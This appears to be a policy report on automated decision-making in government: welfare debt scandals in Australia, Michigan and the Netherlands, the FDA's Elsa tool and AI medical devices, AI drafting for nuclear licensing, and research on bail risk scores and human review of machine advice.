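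In 2020 the government decided to cancel all debts based on averaging. A class action brought a further A$112 million in compensation in 2021. Justice Murphy then saw little evidence that ministers and officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later uncovered new evidence, and in June 2026 Justice Beach approved another A$475 million in compensation. The money is for about 125,000 registered claimants, according to Garbutt-Young in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*.

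The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone pursued for a debt. Beach notes many documented deaths connected with Robodebt. Services Australia expects payments to claimants who chose an individual assessment to start in mid-2028, almost 13 years after the scheme began (*New robodebt class action settlement*).

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The agency was under financial pressure. It had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to a 2024 policy briefing from the University of Michigan's Ford School. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' records and sent claimants a questionnaire about any mismatches. If a claimant didn't reply in time, or gave an answer that matched a pattern the agency considered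 suspicious, the software could record a finding of fraud and add a large penalty. Claimants' lawyers alleged that MiDAS also spread earnings evenly over a quarter, much as Robodebt spread them over a year.

Michigan's unemployment agency made about 50,000 fraud findings between October 2013 and August 2015. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* says the state acknowledged a 93% error rate among findings that no person had reviewed, and had confirmed more than 20,000 findings as false. These figures imply that no person reviewed about 22,000 of the 50,000 findings, which leaves about 28,000 others.

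That matches the roughly 28,000 cases the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency was re-examining in 2017, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The agency had reversed 47.5% of the cases it had looked at that year. If staff had played some part in these cases, their involvement roughly halved the error rate, but the agency was still wrong almost half the time. The total would then be about 34,000 false accusations.

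A news report quoted by Boing Boing (2016) says Michigan's unemployment agency began requiring staff to review fraud findings shortly before the state's auditor general published a scathing report. Claimants sued in 2015. In 2017 the agency announced $20.8 million in refunds. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* quotes state Democrats who said some families had already lost their homes or gone bankrupt.

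Compensation took much longer. The state's supreme court ruled in 2022 that claimants were entitled to money for what they had been through, and the attorney general then agreed to pay $20 million (Michigan Public, 2022). The settlement covered only people from whom the state had first taken money after a certain date, so some people who had been falsely accused were not eligible. A judge gave final approval 15 months later (Bridge Michigan).

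### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Parents in the Netherlands receive a childcare allowance in advance, and the tax administration can reclaim it if they turn out not to qualify. From 2013 the administration used a machine-learning model to score applications for risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One of the inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials received no explanation of why a case had scored highly.

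The model only selected cases, and officials made the decisions that ruined families. They interpreted the law as all-or-nothing, so a parent who could not prove they had paid a small part of the childcare costs could lose the whole year's allowance and owe tens of thousands of euros. Officials also accused many parents of intent or gross negligence, which generally ruled out a payment plan. In 2021, a common estimate was that the administration had wrongly accused about 26,000 parents, and the government later recognised many more victims.

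The Dutch ombudsman called for compensation for several hundred families in 2017, and a lawyer at the tax administration gave similar advice that year. The highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing interpretation until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry published a damning report in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. The government offered each victim €30,000, but assessing larger individual losses took years longer.

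### How much of this did automation cause?

The Dutch repayment demands would have been just as harsh if officials had applied the same rules by hand, so their harshness came from the policy rather than the automation. The model affected who faced scrutiny, and its use of nationality was discriminatory, but changing the model would not have helped a parent whom officials found another way.

Robodebt demands based only on income averaging would have been unlawful even if clerks had calculated them. But clerks would have struggled to raise debts against 433,000 people in four years, and some would probably have noticed that a person had lost a job in December. The policy was therefore unlawful regardless of automation, which accounted for most of the scale. Automation had a larger role in Michigan because fraud depends on intent, which a mismatch between two records can't establish. Even there,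 officials chose to let the software impose penalties without anyone checking its findings.

Bad data does not fully explain these failures. In Australia, tax records that were accurate about a person's annual income could still produce a false debt, because the law required fortnightly figures. At the VA, the software could read a death certificate correctly but leave the rest of the evidence out of the decision.

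How agencies handled missing information mattered more. If the VA's software lacks information it needs to grant a claim, it sends the claim to a member of staff. In Australia and Michigan, agencies could base a debt or a fraud finding on a person's failure to reply. This put the burden of proof on people who might have moved house, lost their records or not understood the letter. The Dutch all-or-nothing rule did something similar to parents with a missing receipt.

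All of these agencies received warnings, but officials didn't act on them in time. Individual appeals were not enough, because a person who won at the Australian tribunal had only their own debt corrected. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a system for alerting senior officials to significant tribunal decisions, and a body with the power to audit automated decisions. It also recommended that agencies make their automated rules available to independent experts.

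In one respect, the VA's errors are a more relevant warning for safety approvals than the false debts are. People with false debts complained loudly, but a family that receives a benefit by mistake has little reason to report it. A company whose unsafe product gets a licence also has little reason to report the error, so random checks are especially important.

In *The Challenges of AI Decision-Making in Government and Administrative Law*, Sheehy and Ng respond to Robodebt by proposing a "Golden Rule" under which systems could approve claims automatically but would have to send every negative decision to a human reviewer. They would also assign an advocate by default to anyone whose claim fails. The rule would probably have spared many people in Michigan, where almost all the unreviewed findings were wrong. It would have done less in the Netherlands, where people already made the decisions.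 In Australia it would have worked only if the reviewers had the authority and time to obtain actual payslips, since a reviewer who repeated the averaging would have reached the same false debt.

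## How far do drug, device and nuclear regulators rely on AI?

The systems described so far mostly compare records with rules that people have written. Deciding whether a new drug, medical device or reactor is safe also means weighing scientific evidence. Officials still make those decisions, but they now use language models for some of the reading and drafting. Thousands of FDA staff use such tools. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, most uses are still pilots.

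### How a medical device reaches the market

The FDA divides medical devices into three classes by risk. Most low-risk (Class I) devices, such as bandages, need no review before sale. The others reach the market by three main routes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

Most moderate-risk (Class II) devices go through the 510(k) process. The manufacturer chooses a similar device already legally on the market and submits evidence that the new one is "substantially equivalent" to it in intended use, technology and performance. The two may differ technically if the differences raise no new kind of safety question and the data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one.

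A new kind of device with low or moderate risk has no such precedent, so its manufacturer submits a De Novo request. The FDA then decides whether particular controls, such as a required test or warning, would make the risks acceptable. If so, it creates a new category. Later manufacturers can cite the device in their own 510(k) submissions, so one mistaken De Novo decision can affect many later clearances.

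High-risk (Class III) devices, such as pacemakers, generally need premarket approval. The manufacturer must provide clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective, and showing that it resembles an older device is not enough.

Each route mixes document checks with judgments about evidence.

| Route | Document checks | Judgments about evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Is the file complete? Is the older device legally on the market? Do the test reports follow the standards they cite? | Do the technical differences raise new safety questions? Do the tests show equal safety and performance? |
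| De Novo | Is the file complete? Does the FDA already have a category for this device? | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? Which controls would make the risks acceptable? |
| Premarket approval | Is the file complete? Do the summary tables match the trial data? | Was the trial well designed? Does it show that the device is safe and effective for the patients who will use it? |

The division is rough, because even a 510(k) review, which looks like a simple comparison, can require judgment. Software can list every difference between two insulin pumps, but if the new pump calculates doses differently, someone has to decide whether that creates a new danger.

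Document checks are the easier part to hand to AI. *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) quotes an FDA reviewer who used the agency's AI assistant to compare test reports with international standards. The reviewer found two minor mistakes, but only by checking the answers. This result is encouraging, though it is one person's experience.

### Elsa, agents and HALO

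The FDA launched this assistant, called Elsa, on June 2, 2025. It runs on a large language model and grew out of an earlier tool at the agency's drug centre. The FDA said staff were already using Elsa to speed up reviews of clinical trial protocols. It could also summarise reports of side effects and compare drug labels. Marty Makary, then the commissioner, said one reviewer had told him that Elsa did in six minutes work that used to take two to three days.

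That saving applies to only one of the many tasks in a review. At a conference in May 2026, officials estimated that staff had been spending about half their time gathering information from guidance, past decisions and submissions (Turow, 2026, *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*). If AI did all of that work and nobody had to check it, a reviewer could handle at most twice as many applications.

In December 2025 the FDA gave all its employees access to AI agents, which can plan and carry out a series of steps. It listed premarket reviews, "review validation" and inspections among the tasks the agents could help with. Using them was optional.

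Elsa 4.0 followed on May 6, 2026, together with HALO, a platform that combines more than 40 systems and sources of data. Staff previously had to upload documents for Elsa to read, but the FDA has begun connecting Elsa to HALO so that staff can use Elsa to search the agency's own files. Athni (2026), in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*, gives the example of a reviewer assessing a new surgical implant, who could search earlier submissions, clearances of related devices, trial results and malfunction reports all at once. Athni warns that a retrieval error could spread through the whole review.

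HALO also creates a risk to confidentiality, because the FDA is not allowed to use one company's application to inform its review of another's. *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that an official said HALO separates data by centre. Separating the drug centre's data from the device centre's does not by itself keep two drug companies' files apart. The agency also stresses that its models are not trained on company data, but a model can still reveal a document that it retrieves.

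Use of these tools has grown quickly. In June 2025, about 6,000 employees used Elsa in an average week. By December more than 70% of staff had used it, with the highest adoption in the device and biologics centres, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA says agentic AI is used for premarket reviews*. In April 2026 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told a congressional committee that more than 90% of FDA reviewers were using AI tools. None of these figures separates minor uses, such as tidying up meeting notes, from relying on an AI summary of a trial.

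### Invented studies and missing measurements

In July 2025, three FDA employees told CNN that Elsa, the agency's generative AI tool, had invented studies or misrepresented real ones (Engadget, *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*, 2025). One said that anything staff lacked time to double-check was unreliable. Some of the six current and former employees CNN interviewed described Elsa as helpful for work such as meeting notes and summaries (Gizmodo, *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*). The health department replied that CNN had taken information out of context and relied on some people who had never used the current version.

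A month earlier Jeremy Walsh, the FDA's first chief AI officer, had said that Elsa could not make things up when working from a document library, because it had to cite the documents. Walsh later told the trade publication Regulatory Focus (2025) that in ordinary use Elsa could hallucinate like any other language model. Forced citations make a fabricated study easy to catch, because its link leads to no document. They help less when the study is real but the summary is wrong, because the reviewer has to read the study to find the error.

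These complaints date from Elsa's first two months. The FDA has since replaced the underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, with Google's Gemini, and language models have improved a great deal, so invented studies are probably rarer now. But Steven Musser, a senior official in the FDA's food programme, said at the 2026 conference that an AI tool might report that 100 papers find a substance dangerous and three do not, without assessing which studies were well designed. A capable model can criticise a study's design if asked, so this problem may stem as much from how the FDA uses its tools as from what they can do.

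No one appears to have published a measurement of whether Elsa has made reviews better or worse. The FDA has an internal system, REN Bench, for testing language models on its own datasets, but no results seem to be public. Officials have given an accuracy figure of 98%, but that is for blacking out confidential information in documents the agency releases. The FDA's *Large Language Models for Interrogating Drug Labels* (2026) describes academic researchers' work with the Office of Generic Drugs on a benchmark for language models that answer questions about drug labels. A model that does well on such questions might still not help a reviewer notice a flaw in a trial.

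The FDA could test Elsa's effect on reviews directly by giving the same past applications to reviewers with and without it. Senior staff who didn't know which reviewers had used Elsa could then count the serious problems each group missed. The agency expects comparable care from companies. Before Elsa's launch, FDA Law Blog's *A Chihuahua or a Muffin?* asked whether the FDA could meet, on its short timetable, the standards it sets for makers of AI devices.

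### Who decides, and who checks

Elsa displays a notice that it is not a "decision maker" and that human experts must make all regulatory decisions. An official gave the same assurance about drug approvals in June 2025 (Kelly, 2025, *US FDA’s Elsa AI Platform Is Not Guiding Regulatory Decisions, Official Says*). In May 2026 officials repeated that AI was making no regulatory decisions but did not rule out that it might in future (Hogan Lovells, *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*). Walsh had already spoken of moving towards reviewing and approving applications in real time.

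AI does influence official action short of approval. In a pilot, the FDA uses it to identify low-risk facilities for a one-day inspection instead of a fuller one. Officials also acknowledged using it in connection with warning letters about promotional material.

Staff are the main protection against AI errors. The FDA says its experts verify "all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". Doing this fully would use up much of the time Elsa saves, and Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the agency is still short of people. Athni also worries that reviewers who regularly rely on AI summaries will gradually lose the skill to spot errors in them.

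Several leaders of the FDA's AI programme have left. Makary resigned on May 12, 2026, six days after the release of Elsa 4.0, and a series of senior departures followed (Turow, 2026, *FDA Leadership Upheaval*). Walsh left within days, and AgencyIQ's *More FDA leaders are departing* found no announcement of a successor. Sridhar Mantha, the acting chief information officer, also left. Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official who worked on AI policy, told PharmaVoice that it was unclear who now governed AI across the agency and that the FDA was still not open enough about how it uses AI.

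Kyle Diamantas, who took over as acting commissioner, kept AI as a priority but is now leaving as well. Sara Brenner, a former member of the device centre's staff, will replace him, also on an acting basis (Gardner (2026), *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*). The tools are likely to survive these changes because so many staff use them, but it is less certain that anyone senior will insist on measuring them.

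### Devices that make the decision themselves

The FDA gives some of the devices it regulates more authority to make decisions than it gives its own software. By June 2026 it had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most through the 510(k) route and many in radiology. Many help a clinician read an image. IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised through the De Novo route in April 2018, was the first to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image.

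IDx-DR is software that screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes and send it the images, and it either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in 12 months.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the software in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten clinics. Clinic staff with no experience of retinal photography took the pictures after brief training. The researchers compared the software's results with an independent reading centre's grades of more detailed images of the same patients' eyes.

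Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and IDx-DR detected 173 of them (87.4%). It gave the correct result for 556 of the 621 others (89.5%). Both figures exceeded the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the researchers had set in advance. Abràmoff founded the company that makes IDx-DR, but the preset targets and independent grading left limited room for bias.

IDx-DR's false negatives are the equivalent of false approvals. Of the 581 people it classified as not needing a specialist, 25 (4.3%) had the disease. That may be tolerable, because the disease usually progresses slowly, patients should return in a year, and many would otherwise have had no eye examination. The trial could measure the error rate directly because experts could examine the same eyes soon afterwards.

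### Approving changes in advance

The FDA evaluates a device as submitted, and a significant change usually requires a new submission. This suits a hip implant better than software that its maker retrains every few months. Congress therefore authorised predetermined change control plans in 2022, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make and how it will assess them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a further submission, as long as the device remains safe and effective. The agency published its final recommendations on these plans for AI devices in August 2025.

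Suppose the maker of an eye-screening system wants to retrain it for a new camera. The plan could require the new version to detect disease in at least 170 of 200 patients who have it, or 85%. The company could release a version that passes, but would have to go back to the FDA for any change outside the plan. This resembles grant-only automation because a test the FDA has approved in advance takes the place of a reviewer, although the applicant runs the test.

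A company could keep retraining until a version passes by luck. A version that truly detects only 83% of cases has about a 26% chance of reaching 170 out of 200. If the company tries five such versions, each on a new group of patients, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1-(1-0.26)^5 \approx 0.78.$$

A good plan would therefore limit the number of attempts or require the software to beat the target by a margin. It would also keep the test images away from the engineers, who could otherwise tune the software to them.

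### Testing a device like a doctor

Generative AI is harder to assess in this way than IDx-DR, which gives one of two results. A medical chatbot can answer an unlimited range of questions, and its performance may vary between settings. The Congressional Research Service found that, as of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative device. In March, however, the FDA had given its "breakthrough" designation to a patient-facing application from RecovryAI.

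In August an FDA discussion paper suggested a "competency-based approach" to assessing AI devices, similar to how doctors are evaluated (Axios, *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, 2026). The agency is seeking comments on the paper, which is not guidance. The idea has some appeal. Doctors pass examinations and practise under supervision before they work independently, but nobody checks their answers to every possible question in advance. A general-purpose medical AI could go through similar stages.

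But an examination tests only a sample of what a doctor needs to know. This works for doctors because people who can answer the difficult questions usually know the basics too. A model could outscore most doctors and still make a mistake that no doctor would. The questions could also have been in its training data. A faulty model could harm far more patients than a weak doctor, because every copy would make the same error. A model that passed an examination would therefore still need close monitoring after release. Congress has told the FDA to report on whether it needs new powers for such monitoring.

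In the United States, individual states license doctors. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

### Nuclear licensing

The NRC has moved more cautiously than the FDA. Its *How We Are Using AI* rules out AI as a substitute for professional judgment or legal interpretation. The agency's AI inventory, last updated in January 2026, has four entries. Two were in use. SimplifAI is a chatbot that uses the agency's documents to answer questions, and Microsoft's Copilot helps with routine office work. The agency was still preparing the other two, which would give staff access to several commercial models.

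The NRC's inventory understates the agency's use of AI. Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, said in March 2026 that the inventory groups many uses together (FedScoop, *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests*, 2026). Sall added that most uses were still pilots and that the agency's tests of OpenAI and Google models used only public data.

The NRC's plans go further. *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (Flanders) lists reviews of applications to renew a plant's licence or raise its power output, and repeat reviews of advanced reactor designs the agency has already assessed. These are sensible places to start because the NRC can compare the AI's work with its own earlier decisions. In the plan, the NRC promises indicators of success but does not yet specify any.

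On the applicant's side, the Department of Energy has tested whether AI can write part of a licence application. Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) describes the trial of Gordian, a tool from Everstar, which worked with Microsoft and two national laboratories. The team gave Gordian existing safety analyses for a generic gas-cooled reactor, a small test reactor and the laboratory site, along with NRC documents and federal regulations. Experts also wrote instructions for each section, including one to cite a source for every statement.

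Gordian produced a 208-page chapter in about a day, which the department says would normally take a team four to six weeks. An expert who read it considered it consistent with a first draft. The chapter was incomplete, which the department attributes to the preliminary documents Gordian worked from.

Gordian also had trouble distinguishing a parameter's safety limits from its operating range. Suppose a reactor's coolant normally runs between 700°C and 750°C, and its safety limit is 900°C, above which the fuel might be damaged. If the application gives 900°C as the top of the operating range, operators could run the reactor with no safety margin. If it gives 750°C as the safety limit, the reactor might shut down unnecessarily. Both numbers appear in the source documents, so a reviewer who checked only that the cited source contained the number would miss either mistake.

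The department plans to develop a tool for finding and resolving discrepancies and wants to set up a working group on AI with the NRC. It has not given an error rate for the chapter, so it is hard to tell how close Gordian is to being useful in a real application.

### Speed or a ban

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, wants the government to ban generative AI from nuclear permitting. Its *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* argues that language models are often inaccurate and that even tiny errors could lead to a catastrophe. It also stresses that operators must show that they can control a reactor's risks and take responsibility for doing so. A company that relies on AI to produce its safety case may understand its own reactor less well.

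Some of AI Now's evidence is weaker than it looks. It dates from 2024 and 2025, and one study tested models on short factual questions answered from memory, whereas Gordian works from documents. A more relevant study found that models overgeneralise when they summarise scientific papers. Gordian's errors over limits also support AI Now's case, since they occurred despite the citations and the experts' instructions.

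The argument for using AI to speed up the work is that it can do the drafting and leave experts more time for review. The Energy Department adds that Gordian can detect missing or inconsistent information that several rounds of human checking might miss. Thorough checking would not cancel out the time saved. An engineer who spent half an hour on each of the 208 pages would finish in 104 hours, or less than three weeks.

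*From Queue to Quality*, by the free-market think tank R Street Institute, makes a similar case for the FDA's tobacco reviews. It points out that the agency took almost five years to decide on ZYN nicotine pouches and almost four on the Vuse Alto e-cigarette. Cigarettes kill more than 480,000 Americans a year, so keeping less harmful products off the market may lead to more deaths, though R Street accepts that nobody can calculate how many. It proposes using AI to check whether files are complete, search thousands of pages, compare tables and verify calculations. People would still decide whether the studies are trustworthy and whether a product would benefit public health.

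This division of work is sensible, but R Street does not show that these tasks caused most of the delay. The tobacco centre cut its backlog by about 70% during 2025 and later reviewed six nicotine pouches in three months. How it did so is not yet public, so AI may or may not have helped.

The danger of a reactor accident justifies more checking, but it does not mean that every use of AI makes a licence less safe. A complete ban would also stop engineers from using AI to find documents that give different values for the same limit. A narrower rule could allow AI drafts if a qualified engineer checks the value and meaning of every safety limit against the original analysis. The NRC should not rely on a similar model to catch what the applicant's model missed, because both might misread the same passage.

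## Is the machine more accurate than the official, and does human review improve it?

The FDA, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the VA all rely on staff to catch a machine's mistakes. That makes sense only if an official and a machine together do better than either would alone. Researchers have compared these arrangements most thoroughly in bail decisions. After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant can go home until trial, and whether to demand a cash deposit first. In many places the judge also receives a risk score. Bail suits this kind of research because researchers can find out fairly quickly whether released defendants turn up in court.

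### Judges against a machine in New York

Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) compared New York City's judges with a machine-learning model. *Man and Machine* (2026), Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review of research on AI in the courts, explains that the model builds a series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It estimates each defendant's risk of "crime", which in this study mostly means failing to appear in court.

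If the judges had jailed the same number of people but followed the model in choosing them, the simulated crime rate would have fallen by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, they could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. Following the model could have achieved these gains while reducing racial disparities.

The judges struggled most with high-risk defendants. They released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the range of risk, rather than mainly the riskiest. The judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they were more likely to release a high-risk defendant if that charge was minor.

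Even a model trained only to copy the judges' decisions did better than the judges, presumably because it learned their usual judgment without the lapses. This is encouraging for the FDA's experimental import models, which also learned from officers' decisions.

### The outcomes nobody sees

Nobody knows whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have come back to court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes (the "labels" a model learns from) appear in the data. Jailed defendants might not have behaved like released ones with the same record, because the judge may have jailed them for something missing from the data, such as a gang tattoo.

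Kleinberg and colleagues got around much of this problem because New York assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so different judges had similar defendants on average. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers can have the model pick ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. Because they know how all 90 behaved, they can count the failures among the remaining 80 and compare them with the failures among the strict judge's 80. The method can't show what would happen if a court released people whom even the most lenient judges jail. For those defendants, the researchers had to try several assumptions.

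A regulator creates the same gap whenever it refuses a product. If the FDA refuses a heart monitor, no patient uses it, so there is no record of the harm it would have done or the lives it would have saved. False approvals eventually appear in the records as injuries and recalls, but there is almost no evidence of false refusals, so a model trained on those records will have much more evidence about the first kind of error than the second.

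In *Harmonizing Safety and Speed*, Zhalechian, Saghafian and Robles (2024) trained a model on records of more than 31,000 medical devices that the FDA had cleared through the 510(k) route, to predict which ones the manufacturer would later recall. Recent recalls of the older devices that an applicant cited for comparison were an important predictor. The FDA keeps its refusals, about 5% of applications, confidential, so the training data did not include them.

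Zhalechian and colleagues propose a policy in which software would recommend clearing a device if its predicted recall risk was below 6% and refusing it if the risk was above 17.7%. Humans would check these recommendations only briefly, and FDA experts would fully review the devices in between. In a simulation on 9,572 past applications, the policy reduced recalls by 32.9% and full reviews by 40.5%. It would have refused 325 devices that manufacturers later recalled, but also about 830 that they never recalled.

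Zhalechian and colleagues consider these false refusals tolerable because patients could usually get a nearly identical device. But a similar device may have similar faults, so the safety gain from refusing the first one may also be smaller than it looks. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triage Score* that a risk score predicts what will happen if nobody intervenes. In bail decisions, it doesn't distinguish defendants whom cash bail would keep from offending from those who would offend anyway, or those whom bail would make more likely to offend. Similarly, the benefit of refusing a device depends on whether patients would be safer with what they would get instead.

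A version of this policy that automates only grants is more attractive. It would not prevent any recalls, because all the simulated reduction comes from refusals, but it would still save the FDA a full review of about 28% of applications. The published figures imply that manufacturers later recalled about 3% of the devices in those applications, compared with 10.3% of all the devices.

Recalls are an imperfect measure of safety. American devices had more recalls than most foreign ones, and Zhalechian and colleagues suspect that frequent inspections and lawsuits lead American firms to find and report more defects. A model trained on recalls may therefore partly predict which firms get inspected. Bail scores have the same weakness when they use arrests to measure crime.

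### COMPAS and two kinds of fairness

COMPAS is a commercial risk score that American courts have used for decisions such as bail and sentencing. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have a high-risk label. The company behind COMPAS, then called Northpointe, replied that a high score meant much the same for both groups, because similar shares of high-scoring Black and white defendants went on to reoffend.

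Both claims can be true at once. Suppose a score labels people in two groups, A and B, and half of group A but only a fifth of group B will reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People with a high-risk label | 50 | 20 |
| Correct high-risk labels | 30 | 12 |
| Wrong high-risk labels | 20 | 8 |
| Share of high-risk labels that are correct | 60% | 60% |
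| Share of non-reoffenders with a high-risk label | 40% (20 of 50) | 10% (8 of 80) |

The high-risk label is equally reliable for both groups, and 60% of reoffenders in each group receive it. But people who will not reoffend are four times as likely to receive it in group A as in group B.

No cleverer score would remove the conflict unless it was perfect. Let $b$ be the share of a group that reoffends, $R$ the share of reoffenders the score catches and $P$ the share of its high-risk labels that are correct. Correct labels then make up $bR$ of the group, all high-risk labels make up $bR/P$, and wrong ones make up the difference, $bR(1-P)/P$. Dividing by the share who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

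$$\text{FPR} = \frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{1-P}{P}\cdot R.$$

If $P$ and $R$ are the same for both groups, the group with the higher $b$ must have the higher false positive rate. A court could equalise the false positive rates by using a higher threshold for group A, but then a high-risk label would no longer mean the same thing for everyone. Choosing between these kinds of fairness is a value judgment, like choosing the ratio of losses that sets an approval threshold. The difference in $b$ may be partly an artefact, if the police arrest one group more often for the same conduct.

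The conflict will also arise in product approvals if unsafe products are more common in some groups of applicants. For example, if first-time importers break the rules more often than established ones, a first-time importer with safe goods will face more delays than an established importer with safe goods, even if the flags are equally reliable for both groups.

COMPAS and similar scores are only moderately accurate. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen person who reoffends above a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial scores, including COMPAS, in which AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. A regulator would want much higher accuracy from software that approves reactors, though the official it replaces might be no more accurate than these scores.

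### What judges do with the advice

The New York study compared judges with a machine, but in practice the judge receives a score and then decides. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of this arrangement in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial randomised whether the judge in each of 1,891 bail cases received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a simple score based on age and criminal history that comes with a recommendation.

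The PSA had little effect on judges' decisions. Judges agreed with its recommendation in 70% of cases when they hadn't seen it and in 75.5% when they had. Seeing it did not measurably improve their accuracy. Following the PSA in every case would have been less accurate than leaving the decision to the judges, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have offended. A language model also did worse than the judges, though models have improved a great deal since.

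This study and the New York one measured different things, so their apparently opposite results are not directly comparable. The PSA is much simpler than Kleinberg and colleagues' model. In cases where judges decided without the PSA, it recommended cash bail 36% of the time, while the judges imposed cash bail 25% of the time. Most defendants do not offend, so a harsher rule will usually produce more false positives even if it ranks defendants equally well. The PSA's threshold for recommending cash bail, rather than its ability to predict, may explain part of its poor performance.

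Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, avoided this problem by comparing each judge with a score at the same release rate. They studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges often overrode the algorithm's recommendation. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, for example, they estimated how many would have missed court or faced a new arrest if the score had been used to choose the 80%.

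When judges overrode the score, 90% of them got worse results than if they had followed it, and the other 10% got better results. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, a 15% increase. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by overriding at random.

The good judges were no more experienced than the others, but fewer had worked in law enforcement. They overrode the score about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants with similar observed characteristics. They seem to have made better use of information the score didn't include, such as a defendant's mental health, drug problems or finances. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and became harsher after a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

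A recommendation can also change a decision without improving the judge's knowledge of the case. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. The results fit the idea that a recommendation lowers the judge's risk of blame, because the judge can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges up for re-election followed advice to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. A safety reviewer who signs off on a machine's approval could be similarly protected from blame.

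Judges often depart from recommendations even after seeing them. Imai, Shin and colleagues ran a second trial of the PSA in Utah, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. When the PSA recommended release without cash bail, judges still required cash in about 80% of cases if they hadn't seen the recommendation and in 72% if they had. The Utah judges were harsher than the score, whereas those in Wisconsin had been more lenient, so a result from one place is a poor guide to another.

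### Newer experiments with language models

Bail is only one kind of decision, and most bail scores use older statistical methods. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments on many tasks. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Adding AI improved people's results when they were better than the AI on their own, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better.

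Those experiments mostly predate generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI only. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, so the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. But people with AI still did worse, by 0.35 standard deviations, than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

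AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction for the newer analysis, and only 171 of its 1,955 effects include a comparison with AI alone. Results also vary widely between experiments. Still, the two analyses agree on the main pattern even though they cover almost entirely different studies. AI usually helps an official, but an agency may get better results by using only the official or only the AI, whichever is better at the particular task. As models improve, that will more often be the AI.

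The new experiment most relevant to approvals concerns unpaid debts. If a debtor doesn't respond to a lawsuit, an American court can rule for the creditor by default. In Los Angeles, only 6% of defendants in debt cases respond, so usually nobody argues for refusing the creditor's request, as is also true of many licence applications. The court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each request, checking a file that averages 55 pages against more than a dozen legal requirements.

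*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 default judgments that the court had granted. The court should have refused 4% of them outright and reduced the amount in 10%, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have corrected before the court granted them. If the 4% rate holds for the 30,000 requests that the court's staff may review in a year, the court approves about 1,200 that it should refuse.

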